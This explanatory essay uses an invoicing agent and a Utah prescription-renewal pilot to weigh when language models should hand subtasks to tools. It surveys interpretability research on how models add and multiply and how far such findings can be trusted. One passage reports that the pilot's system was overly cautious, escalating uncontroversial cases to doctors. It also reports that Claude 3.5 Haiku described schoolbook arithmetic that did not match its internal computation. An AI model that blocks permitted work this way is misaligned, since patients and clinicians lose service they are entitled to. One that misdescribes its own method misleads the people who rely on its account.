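# Using mechanistic evidence to decide which subtasks an AI should delegate to tools

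## AI agents, their tools, and three rules for using them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can call other programs between them. These programs, such as calculators, databases, code interpreters and search engines, are its tools. For many subtasks, the model can either produce the answer itself or use a tool, and someone has to decide which. Engineers call this kind of decision function allocation, and they have debated it for about seventy-five years, mostly for people and machines. For language models, the decision is usually based on test scores. Mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, tries to find out what computation a network performs to produce an answer, which provides another kind of evidence.

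Suppose a small consultancy has an agent prepare its invoices. A consultant has worked 37 hours at €86.50 an hour and spent €412.80 on travel, and sales tax is 20%. The agent has to read the hours off a timesheet, find the rate the client agreed to, multiply the two, add the travel, apply the tax to get a total of €4,335.96, write a covering note, and send the note with the invoice. The model can write the note without a tool, but it needs one to send anything, because a language model on its own only produces text. The agreed rate is in the firm's records, so even a very capable model has to look it up.

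Whether to use a tool for the arithmetic is less clear. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for software developers, recommends tools for actions with outside effects and for fresh or private data, and advises against them where the model can answer from its training alone. A multiplication falls between these cases because the model can answer, but perhaps not reliably. The tax rate is similar, since the model probably saw the figure in training but the government may have changed it since then. For subtasks like these, it helps to consider tool necessity, which is whether a given model needs a tool to do a given subtask reliably. The answer can change with a new model.

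### How a tool call works

The model can only request the calculator, and the harness, which is the software around the model, runs it. Before the task starts, the application gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. When the agent reaches the multiplication, the model writes a structured request instead of ordinary prose, giving the tool's name, "calculator", and the expression 37 × 86.50. The harness runs the calculator and adds the result, 3,200.50, to the text the model is working from. The model then continues writing, and either makes another request or finishes. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps and says the result is normally returned as a string of text.

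*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle formally. A tool consists of a name *n*, a description *d*, a set of parameters *p* and an executable function *e*. The model sees *n*, *d* and *p*, but not *e*. It outputs a call *c* = ⟨*n*, args⟩, and the system computes *r* = *e*(args). The model then samples the rest of its text, *s*′, from *P*(*s*′ | *q*, *T*, *c*, *r*), where *q* is the user's request and *T* is the list of tools.

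When a model uses a tool, it still picks the tool, fills in the arguments and copies the result into the invoice. If it enters 73 hours into a calculator when the timesheet has 37, the calculation will be correct but the invoice will be wrong. OpenAI therefore advises developers to use code to pass in any value the application already knows, so that the model can't get it wrong. Tools also differ in how predictable they are. A calculator's behavior is easy to describe completely, but Hallinan and colleagues point out that even a search engine's builders can't describe in advance how it will handle every query.

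Every request passes through the harness before it is carried out, so the harness is the natural place to enforce rules. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) separates the layer that offers tools to the model from the layer that determines when a proposed action may be carried out. The second layer includes permission rules, approval gates, and checks that run before and after each call. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an expenses agent whose harness includes an instruction to flag anything over $100. The model may fail to follow that instruction, but a check in code can hold back every claim over the limit regardless of what the model does.

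### Mandatory tool use, abstention and scope limits

The developer who trains the model, the deployer who builds it into a product or workplace, and the regulator can each write rules for an agent. The tax line on the invoice shows how their rules differ.

Mandatory tool use is a rule that a class of subtasks must go through a tool, whatever the model would choose. Here it would mean that the agent always takes the rate from the current tax table and never from memory. The deployer usually sets such a rule, sometimes because a regulator requires it, and it applies each time a subtask of that class comes up during the work. OpenAI's interface leaves the choice of tools to the model by default, but a developer can set it to require at least one call, or a call to one named tool. Anthropic has equivalent settings, but according to Anthropic's *Define tools*, using them with its newest models,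 including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, returns an error. With those models, a prompt can encourage a call but cannot guarantee one, so a deployer who wants a guarantee has to build it into the harness, for instance with code that blocks an invoice unless its tax rate matches the table.

Abstention means declining to answer or act, or passing the case to a person. If the table lists two rates and the agent cannot tell which one applies to this service, it should stop and ask. Abstention also happens during the work, but it depends on the individual case rather than the class of subtask. All three parties can influence it. Anthropic describes putting Claude into ambiguous situations in training and reinforcing the choice to pause. A deployer can add triggers in the harness, and a regulator can list circumstances in which a human must take over.

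A scope limit is a restriction, set before deployment, on the tasks or conditions in which a model may be used. The consultancy might confine the agent to domestic clients because foreign sales raise tax questions it does not want a model to handle. The agent then never receives invoices for foreign sales, however confident or doubtful it would be about them. Deployers set most scope limits, developers set some through their terms of use, and regulators set them where the law reserves an activity for licensed people.

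A pilot in Utah has included all three since January 2026. The company Doctronic operates a chatbot that renews prescriptions, and the state has agreed to temporarily waive some of its licensing rules. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) gives the terms. It is a letter to the state's medical licensing board, most of whose members had asked for the pilot to be suspended.

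The scope limit is the most detailed of the rules. The system may only renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not handle controlled substances, start a new drug or alter a treatment plan. About 190 drugs are eligible, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026). The agreement, published by the Utah Department of Commerce (2026), requires the company to keep to the activities and safety protocol in its approved proposal, and any change needs written approval from the director of the state's AI office. The scope is still in dispute. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the chair of the medical board objected to the inclusion of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has since developed a stomach ulcer.

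The state also requires checks on every renewal, including verifying the medicine and screening for drug interactions. Doctronic gets the patient's history from Surescripts, the national prescription network, and uses First Data Bank to check for interactions and allergies. A language model could recall many drug interactions from memory, so the screen is an example of a subtask that a model could attempt but that the system gives to a tool. Utah's AI office has considered also requiring access to the patient's full health record. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it instead recommended a "soft requirement" that encourages patients to share the record or speak to a clinician but does not exclude those who decline.

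The system must abstain and pass a case to a physician when the case falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information. Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, said in July that the system had so far been too cautious and often sent uncontroversial cases to doctors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Physician review in the pilot's first phase is a separate safeguard because it covers every renewal, whether or not the system shows uncertainty. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to automate fully soon. Under the state's plan, a clinician reviews each renewal shortly after it goes out in the second phase, and the third phase uses random sampling. By October, the state's experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August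 AI, which Bruce (2026) covered alongside Doctronic's in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

### Accuracy and internal method

Each move to a new phase in Utah depends on a showing of safety, and the state's letter singles out two measures for the medical board to look at: how often the system agrees with physicians, and how often it escalates. Both are counts of outputs. So is the figure that Doctronic advertises, that clinicians agreed with its treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 encounters, or all but four. (It concerns treatment plans in general and not renewals, so it is weaker support for the pilot than it looks.)

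Accuracy, the share of test answers that are right, is evidence of this type and is often enough. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes an experiment by Goodell and colleagues on clinical calculations. Purpose-built calculators cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents based on Llama models, and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models. These error rates are reason enough to give the models calculators, even without knowing how the errors arise. The review concludes that, in general, validated tools should do the computing, and the language model should choose among them and explain their results.

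Deciding whether to delegate a subtask is harder when the model already scores well on it without tools. The model's internal method is the computation its network uses to turn an input into an answer. The model's explanation of how it got the answer is also output, so it may not match that computation. For example, a model may describe schoolbook multiplication while its network does something else, and models do add numbers by some unusual methods.

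Suppose two models each get 99 invoice totals out of 100 right. One uses a procedure that works for numbers of any length, while the other combines rough estimates with remembered fragments in a way that happens to suit the sums on the test. Should the consultancy let the first do its own arithmetic but make the second call a calculator? Their identical test scores give it no basis for treating them differently. To do so, it would need mechanistic evidence, which is evidence about a model's internal method that researchers get by reading or altering the network's internal states.

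### How researchers look inside a network

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes while processing a particular input are its activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something describable, such as "the sum ends in 5". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Because they thought single neurons usually mix several unrelated functions, they trained a more readable substitute model with 30 million features in place of neurons. They named features by looking at the passages of text that activate them, so the labels are human interpretations and can be rough.

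A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. To build one for the invoice agent, they might run the model on several thousand multiplications, record the activations, mark which answers were wrong, and train the classifier to predict the errors from the activations alone. If the classifier also predicts errors on new multiplications, the activations contain some information about when the model is likely to fail. The probe can't show whether the model uses that information.

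An attribution graph is a partial map, for one prompt, of which features influenced each other and which led to the output. Nodes represent features, and arrows represent influences. For a sum, arrows might run from features for the two last digits to a feature for "the sum ends in 5", and from there to the answer. Researchers keep only the strongest parts of the graph to make it readable. They also add nodes for whatever the substitute network fails to reproduce, which shows how much is missing. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, although they are the part of the computation that moves information from one word to another. Because the graph describes the substitute network, it is a hypothesis about the original model.

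An intervention tests that hypothesis by changing an activation in the original model to see whether it causes the behaviour. If "the sum ends in 5" fixes the final digit, suppressing that feature should make the final digit wrong and leave the others mostly unchanged. If nothing happens, either the graph was wrong or another route in the network has the same effect. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groupings before measuring any effects, which kept them from fitting their interpretation to the results, and they treat a change in the model's output as the most important confirmation. All of this work needs access to the network's internals. A deployer who uses a closed model sees only text, so for most leading commercial models the evidence has to come from the developer or from outsiders given access by the developer.

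## How a model's internal method is found: the case of addition

Researchers have studied how models add more closely than how they do any other subtask. A sum has one right answer, and the school method of adding digits column by column from the right, carrying where needed, is an obvious hypothesis to test. The language models studied so far mostly add in other ways, which several research groups have described in different terms.

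### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it correctly answers with 95. The attribution graph shows two parallel paths of features, one that tracks roughly how large the sum is and another that works out its last digit. It doesn't show the steps a pupil would use, which are to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, and carry the 1 to the tens.

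On the rough path, features for "add something near 57" lead to a feature for "add something near 36 to something near 60", which leads to "the sum is near 92". On the other path, a feature for a number ending in 9 leads to "add something ending in 9", then to "add something ending in 6 to something ending in 9", and then to "the sum ends in 5". It takes both paths to determine the answer, 95, which is the only number ending in 5 within five of 92.

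The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorized addition table. A little algebra explains why the network needs such entries. A feature becomes active when its total input is above zero, and that input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second:

*f*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*x*) + *v*(*y*) + constant

It follows that *f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4). Suppose a feature is active for both 1+4 and 2+3. Then the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature is therefore also active for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. So no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The network first needs features for particular pairs, which a later layer can combine.

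To label the features, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 addition problems from 0+0 to 99+99 and recorded how active each feature was at the equals sign. They plotted the results on a grid with one number on each axis. A feature that responds to only one of the numbers makes a stripe. A feature for a particular total makes a diagonal line. For example, 36+59, 37+58 and 38+57 all equal 95 and lie on the same diagonal. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 makes a grid of dots ten units apart. These plots show a feature's complete response for two-digit addition, so the labels are more reliable than labels based on a sample of text passages.

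Interventions on the original model mostly had the effects that the graph predicted. When the Anthropic team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, activity dropped throughout the last-digit path, while the rough path hardly changed. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. If the same pattern held, suppressing the features for 9 should have produced 92, since 6+6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The match between 98 and 9+9 may therefore be a coincidence. Suppressing the rough features disrupted the estimate of size but not the last-digit path. The tests are better evidence that the two paths are separate than they are for any account of which wrong digit will appear.

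The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the schoolbook method, which does not match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model produced 95 in this longer exchange and found the same features active. They think the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas the circuits that do the adding come directly from the training process.

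The same features are active in text with no plus sign. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for 6 and 9 helps the model predict the year, because the volume number added to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature is also active in astronomical tables, where an observation that starts at minute 6 and lasts 39 minutes ends at minute 45. So the model also uses the method outside the "a+b=" format of the experiments, though Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it recognizes that a table or a citation calls for addition.

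### Heuristics, waves and helices

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had already suggested that models add by combining many partial clues. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they studied individual neurons, mainly in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and described its arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a neuron that responds to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with certain digits, and raises the score of every answer that fits. One neuron, for example, favors results between 4 and 6. No neuron computes the sum. The model gets the right answer because more of the active neurons favor it than favor any other number. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit this description well, and almost none of them represent the complete answer until the last few layers.

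Zhou and colleagues started with how models represent numbers, and reported in 2024 that the representations contain regular waves. A wave with a period of 10 has the same value at 3, 13 and 23, so it records a number's last digit. A wave with a period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and a very long wave indicates a number's approximate size. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) says that Zhou and colleagues studied GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Phi-2, and found that some layers approximate the size of the answer with long waves while others use short waves for the exact part. That division resembles the two paths in Haiku.

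Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the waves into one shape. They modeled a number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, plus cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. As *a* increases, the representation moves steadily along a line while turning in circles, tracing a helix. The model can add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. To add 36 and 59 on a dial with ten positions, start at 6 and move nine places to reach 5, the last digit of the sum. On a dial with a hundred positions, the same operation ends at 95. The identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β gives the cosine of the combined angle from the sines and cosines of the separate angles.

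Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, and they located its stages in GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Attention moves the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position in the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix to an answer. At some layers, the nine-quantity helix matched the activations better than a general-purpose statistical summary with 27 dimensions, which is strong evidence that the model represents numbers as helices. The evidence for how layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices is weaker.

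Waves in a model's representations of numbers are, on their own, weak evidence of its method. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system examined, including Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, and also in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, which involves no model. The researchers then trained two small networks on the same data: a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an LSTM, an older design. The LSTM had the stronger peak at period 10, but a probe could not read a number's last digit from its representations any better than chance. On the transformer, the same probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A peak shows that the average representation of numbers ending in 3 differs from the average for numbers ending in 4. If the individual numbers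 are scattered widely around those averages, the groups still overlap, and the network has no clear last digit to use in a calculation.

Interventions can show whether a model uses such waves, and questions about the calendar provide a good test. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that it answers these questions by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The researchers established this by transplanting activations between prompts. When they moved the relevant part of the internal state for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved the state for "six months after August" into an addition prompt, it tended to answer 14 and sometimes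 114. Transplants in this second direction gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never the name of a month.

The model uses the same adder for weekdays and hours, and the adder often works even when the final answer is wrong. Llama-3.1-8B fails on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October, where the correct sum is 10 + 20 = 30. On the month questions it got wrong, the transplants still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month, so a calendar tool would have prevented the error but a calculator would not.

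Feucht and colleagues traced much of the adding to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons of that type in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period. Those that respond to every tenth sum also write to the part of the representation that holds the period-10 wave, and the other groups do the same for their own periods. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. With both switched off, the model became more likely to answer with a number next to the correct one, because it had lost the information that separates, for example, 14 from 13 and 15.

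Reuse of this type is easier to verify in a network small enough to examine completely. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 59, given either directly or as variables defined earlier in the prompt. The network learned one adding module and used it for both kinds of input. On its own, that module got 99.94% of the number pairs right.

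### Carrying as a noisy estimate

Models rarely make mistakes when adding two small numbers, but they do on longer sums. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of these errors. The paper tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model got 86% of the digits right but only 28% of the complete sums.

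Qwen3-4B writes a number one digit at a time, starting from the left. This makes carrying awkward, because the carry into a column depends on the columns to its right, which the model has not written yet. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry from a continuous quantity, the carry potential. For a given column, let *r*ⱼ be the sum of the digits in the column *j* places to the right. The carry potential is

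Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

and so on to the last column. The true carry is the whole-number part of Φ, written ⌊Φ⌋. The correct digit is the last digit of *r* + ⌊Φ⌋, where *r* is the sum of the column's own digits.

One of the paper's examples is 123 + 392 + 136. The model needs the carry from the tens and units to write the hundreds digit. The tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the first digit of the full sum, 651.

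In 148 + 293 + 158, the tens digits add up to 18 and the units digits to 19, so Φ = 1.8 + 0.19 = 1.99. The carry is again 1 and the hundreds digits add up to 4, so the first digit should be 5 (the sum is 599). But because 1.99 is so close to 2, a model that overestimates Φ by just over 0.01 will carry 2 and write 6.

Wen and colleagues describe such slips with a model of random noise. The network works with Φ + ε instead of Φ, where ε comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and it takes the whole-number part of the result. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the chance of an error is

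*P*(error | Φ) = *Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ)

where *Q*(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The first term covers a carry that comes out too low and the second a carry that comes out too high. Plotted against Φ, the error rate has the shape of a row of bathtubs, with steep sides at the whole numbers and a flat bottom between them.

Qwen3-4B's measured errors follow this shape and are frequent near 1 and 2 and rare near 1.5. The best fit gives σ ≈ 0.05 and accounts for about 80% of the variation in the error rate (*R*² = 0.80). At that noise level, the formula gives an error chance of 42% at Φ = 1.99, 16% at 1.95, 2% at 1.90 and about 3 in 100,000 at 1.80. The fit comes from ten-digit numbers and describes their inner columns best, so these figures only illustrate the three-digit example. At the fifth digit, which the researchers studied most closely, 657 of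 705 errors were off by exactly one, as a wrong carry would produce.

The noise grows quickly as the sum gets longer. Wen and colleagues estimated σ at 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five, where the noise can push even a potential halfway between two whole numbers past one of them. They found similar error curves in Qwen3-8B (σ of about 0.05) and Google's Gemma-3-4B (about 0.07).

Because Φ depends only on the problem, anyone who can send sums to a closed model could plot its errors in the same way. The internal evidence comes from probes and interventions. Probes on final-layer activations could read the last digit of the column's own sum with 98.6% accuracy and the incoming carry with 96.8%. They could read the correct answer with 94.9% accuracy on a set of cases balanced across the ten digits. Wen and colleagues then pushed activations along the direction that separates a carry of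 1 from a carry of 2. In the four cases they describe, two wrong answers with potentials of 1.96 and 2.00 changed after small pushes, while two right answers at 1.62 and 2.36 needed larger ones. The noise model predicts this ordering, although four cases are few.

If the model's activations still contain the correct intermediate values when it writes a wrong digit, those values should make it possible to correct the answer. Wen and colleagues built a consistency check from two probes. One reads the last digit of the column sum, and the other estimates Φ. The check accepts the model's digit if it equals the column sum plus any carry that is plausible given the estimate of Φ and a tolerance on either side. Otherwise, it replaces the digit with the one the two probes imply. They compared the check with three alternatives on Qwen3-4B: overwriting the model's digit with the output of a probe trained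 on correct answers, pushing the activations toward the digit a probe predicts, and telling the model in words that a step looked wrong.

| Method | Digits right | Complete sums right |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.3% | 28.1% |
| Telling the model that the step looks wrong | 79.9% | 26.1% |
| Pushing activations toward a probe's digit | 88.3% | 28.2% |
| Overwriting with a probe for the correct digit | 89.1% | 30.0% |
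| Consistency check, no tolerance | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| Consistency check, tolerance of 0.1 | 89.6% | 32.4% |

The gain is real but small. Even the best version leaves two thirds of the sums wrong, and a calculator would get all of them right. The experiment is useful mainly for what it shows about the errors. Without a tolerance, the check fixes more of the wrong digits but also spoils many right ones near the thresholds, so fewer complete sums come out right. Most of the errors come from the carry. When the researchers gave the check the true carry in place of the probe's estimate, digit accuracy rose to 96.0%, but giving it the true column sum instead raised accuracy only to 90.5%.

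Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not located the circuit that computes the carry potential. Their evidence supports the claim that Qwen3-4B holds something close to Φ and that its errors behave as if noise had been added, but it does not identify a physical source of noise. Because they ran the model so that the same prompt always produces the same answer, "noise" here means whatever makes the estimate slightly wrong in ways that vary from problem to problem.

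### Networks that learn to carry

Networks can learn a more explicit carry when their training requires one. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small transformers (4.8 million parameters) to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. The best network trained with a space between the digits got 89% of the products exactly right, while the only one trained without spaces got 1%. Satariyan et al. suggest that each space gives the network an extra position in which to prepare the next digit.

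In the networks that succeeded, the activations at each space lie on a ring, and their position on it corresponds to the incoming carry, which can be as high as 30 in these problems. To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers took pairs of problems with almost the same column sum but carries of 5 and 10, and copied the activation at one space from the first problem to the second. At the best intermediate layer, the output changed to the digit implied by the copied carry in 84% of cases. The effect was much weaker for some columns because the network first assembles the carry at a neighboring position. The test also cannot fully distinguish the carry from the column's total after carrying, since the pairs matched on everything else.

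Training on addition alone may have a similar effect. Wen and colleagues examined addition-only networks from an earlier study. A partly trained network still had the bathtub-shaped error curve, but in a fully trained one the activations for different digits formed separate clusters with little between them. So transformers can represent carries cleanly. General-purpose models may fail to do so because, as Satariyan and colleagues argue, their training never required it.

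### Multiplication errors follow another pattern

The consultancy's agent has to multiply 37 by 86.50 before it adds anything, so it matters whether the findings about addition also apply to multiplication. Bolton and colleagues tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. When they fitted the noise model to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on products of two-digit numbers, the *R*² was −1.74, which means the fitted curve predicts the errors worse than a flat line at the average error rate would.

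The carry potential is a less natural quantity in multiplication than in addition. It stays below 3 when three numbers are added but reaches 17 in 99 × 99, and a model must also compute several partial products before it can add them. Carries still matter, since accuracy fell as more columns had a carry, but they don't explain where the errors occur.

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its answer had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. In the highest columns this pattern disappeared, and most errors were off by one. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value, which would fit a representation that contains a wave of period 2. This is only a hypothesis, because they studied the models' outputs and did not look inside the models.

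The pattern was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 69.5%, and absent from Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, whose accuracy was so low that they may have been close to guessing. The two Qwen3.5 models had fairly similar accuracy, 60.8% for the smaller and 56.4% for the larger, but their mistakes had clearly different structures.

### Which accounts conflict

Several of these descriptions are compatible because they describe the same computation at different levels. "Active when the sum ends in 5" describes what one feature responds to, and "a wave of period 10" describes how that response repeats over all possible sums. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B fit both descriptions. Anthropic's researchers likewise regard the features in Haiku as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock algorithm. But Haiku also has features for sums that begin with 9 or with 95, which waves don't describe well.

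The carry potential in Qwen3-4B also resembles the rough path in Haiku. Both models seem to combine an exact last digit with an approximate size for the sum, and the answer is right as long as the approximation is close enough. No one has tested whether the two mechanisms are alike in other ways.

The findings on carrying are harder to reconcile. Nikankin and colleagues found no part of the network devoted to carries, while Wen and colleagues could read the carry from Qwen3-4B almost perfectly. How the models split up numbers probably explains some of the difference. Llama 3 treats a whole number of up to three digits as a single unit, so it can write 95 in one step and has no separate tens column to carry into. Qwen3-4B writes each digit separately, so it needs the carry every time. By contrast, the schoolbook explanation Haiku gave cannot be reconciled with its attribution graph.

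The evidence conflicts most clearly on how far the periodic account extends to newer models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 12B, an open model that Google released in 2026. They found a set of 22 directions in its activations that largely controls the answer to a two-digit sum or subtraction. Intervening on only the 11 directions that best matched the waves recovered 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in the same test on Llama-3.1-8B. Waves may therefore be central to Llama's method but only a minor part of Gemma's.

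Their experiments also show that Gemma 4 12B prepares an entire number before it writes the first digit. The researchers took pairs of answers with the same first digit and swapped the part of the activations that has little influence on the next digit. The first digit stayed the same, and the second changed to match the swapped number in 77.6% of cases. They got the same main results with a second open model, Ministral-3-14B.

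Gemma 4 12B is the newest model in these studies with detailed causal evidence, and it is far smaller than the leading commercial models of late 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which researchers traced 36+59 from prompt to answer, dates from October 2024. Llama, Qwen and Gemma differ in how they add, so a current frontier model may not add in any of these ways. Most of the experiments also required the model to answer at once. A model that works through a sum in writing can store carries in its own text, which changes the task considerably. The small multiplying networks of Satariyan and colleagues reached 100% accuracy when the researchers let them write out their steps.

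## How much weight a claim about a model's method can bear

The addition studies support claims of different strengths. Wen and colleagues read the carry from Qwen3-4B's activations, Feucht and colleagues changed Llama-3.1-8B's answers by moving internal states between prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues described a whole procedure for computing 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The consultancy needs to know what such a finding establishes before using it to decide how its agent should handle invoices.

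### Four claims of increasing strength

The weakest claim is that a probe can read information from the model's activations. Researchers support this claim by testing the probe on inputs it was not trained on and comparing it with the same kind of probe on a network that cannot do the task. If a probe could predict which multiplications the invoice agent will get wrong, the consultancy could use it to decide which ones to send to a calculator or a person. The probe would only have to be right often enough on the consultancy's own invoices.

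A causal claim is a claim that changing a piece of information inside the model changes its output. Testing it requires an intervention on that information and control interventions of the same size in random directions, because a large enough change almost anywhere in a network will have some effect. A developer can use a causal finding to decide where to try a correction, but the finding doesn't establish that the model can do the subtask without a tool.

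A procedural claim is that a particular series of steps accounts for a model's behavior. The steps should reproduce the model's answers, including its mistakes, better than rival descriptions do. Such a claim can help a deployer choose the right tool, as one did for Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes about months.

The strongest claim is that the procedure predicts what the model will do on new inputs, preferably of a kind that nobody used to work out the procedure. Researchers should write the prediction down before they run the model. A deployer would need this kind of evidence to let a model skip the calculator on sums unlike those in the test, or to set a scope limit at the point where the procedure should fail. The noise formula for carrying comes closest, since it identifies risky sums before the model attempts them. But even a good predictive claim has a limited range, and this formula fitted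 long additions in Qwen3-4B well but failed on two-digit multiplication in Qwen3.5-2B.

### Plausible results from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions that seemed to respond. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe could still tell positive sentences from negative ones better than chance.

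A random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so a probe can still pick up traces of words such as "awful". Other methods have the same problem. The paper cites Heap and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that split activations into features) to find apparently meaningful features in random transformers, and Sutter and colleagues, who showed that a method for matching networks to algorithms can succeed on random networks.

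The simplest remedy is to run the same analysis on randomized copies of the network and count only the amount by which the trained network's result exceeds theirs. This needs no retraining. With *B* random copies, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below the usual 0.05 threshold. When the researchers applied this comparison to probes, some findings disappeared and others became much smaller.

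An alarm on the invoice agent could still be useful even if a probe on a random network predicted the errors equally well. But the useful information would then be coming from the invoice itself, perhaps from the length of the numbers, and the consultancy could write a rule based on length instead of using the model's activations.

### When an internal correction is a repair

Random controls matter for causal claims too. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) uses them to study whether changing a model's activations can fix its decisions about tools. Each request in its main benchmark, When2Call, has one right action out of four: answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for missing information, or declining. The paper tests seven open models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters.

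For each model, Li and Li first identified common errors, such as calling a tool when the model should have declined. They trained a probe to recognize the activations that accompany each error. When the probe flagged a request, they ran it again with a fixed pattern added to the activations at one layer, chosen to push the model toward the right action. Then they recorded each resulting decision.

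They needed that last step because the same change can be good or bad. Suppose the intervention makes a model ask a question instead of calling a flight-search tool. If the user forgot to name a departure city, asking is right. If no available tool can handle the request, the model should have declined, so both the call and the question are mistakes. If the user gave every detail, the call was right and the intervention has introduced an error.

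All three outcomes were common on Phi-3.5-mini. The probe fired on 200 errors, and the intervention corrected 107 of them, changed 46 to a different wrong action, and left 47 unchanged. The probe also fired on 93 correct decisions, and the intervention made 52 of them wrong. The net gain was 55 correct decisions, but the intervention spoiled more than half of the correct decisions it touched, even with the probe set to a more cautious confidence threshold of 0.9.

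The direction of the push clearly mattered in five of the seven models. On Qwen3-8B, the chosen direction corrected 38 errors, while the best of 59 random directions of the same size corrected 8. On Mistral-7B, the chosen direction produced a net gain of 12 decisions, while random directions produced an average net gain of 29. Without the random controls, the gain of 12 would have looked like evidence that the researchers had found the right direction.

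Li and Li call a correction a repair only if it usually leads to the right action, leaves correct decisions alone, and rests on enough data. They set these criteria in advance for three models, and only Qwen3-8B met them. Of the 52 Qwen3-8B errors that changed, 73% became right, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 85%. The figures for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B were 58% and 63%, but their intervals extended below the required 50%. In Qwen3-8B, the intervention spoiled none of the six correct decisions it was applied to, but with so few cases, the true rate of spoiled decisions could be as high as 39%.

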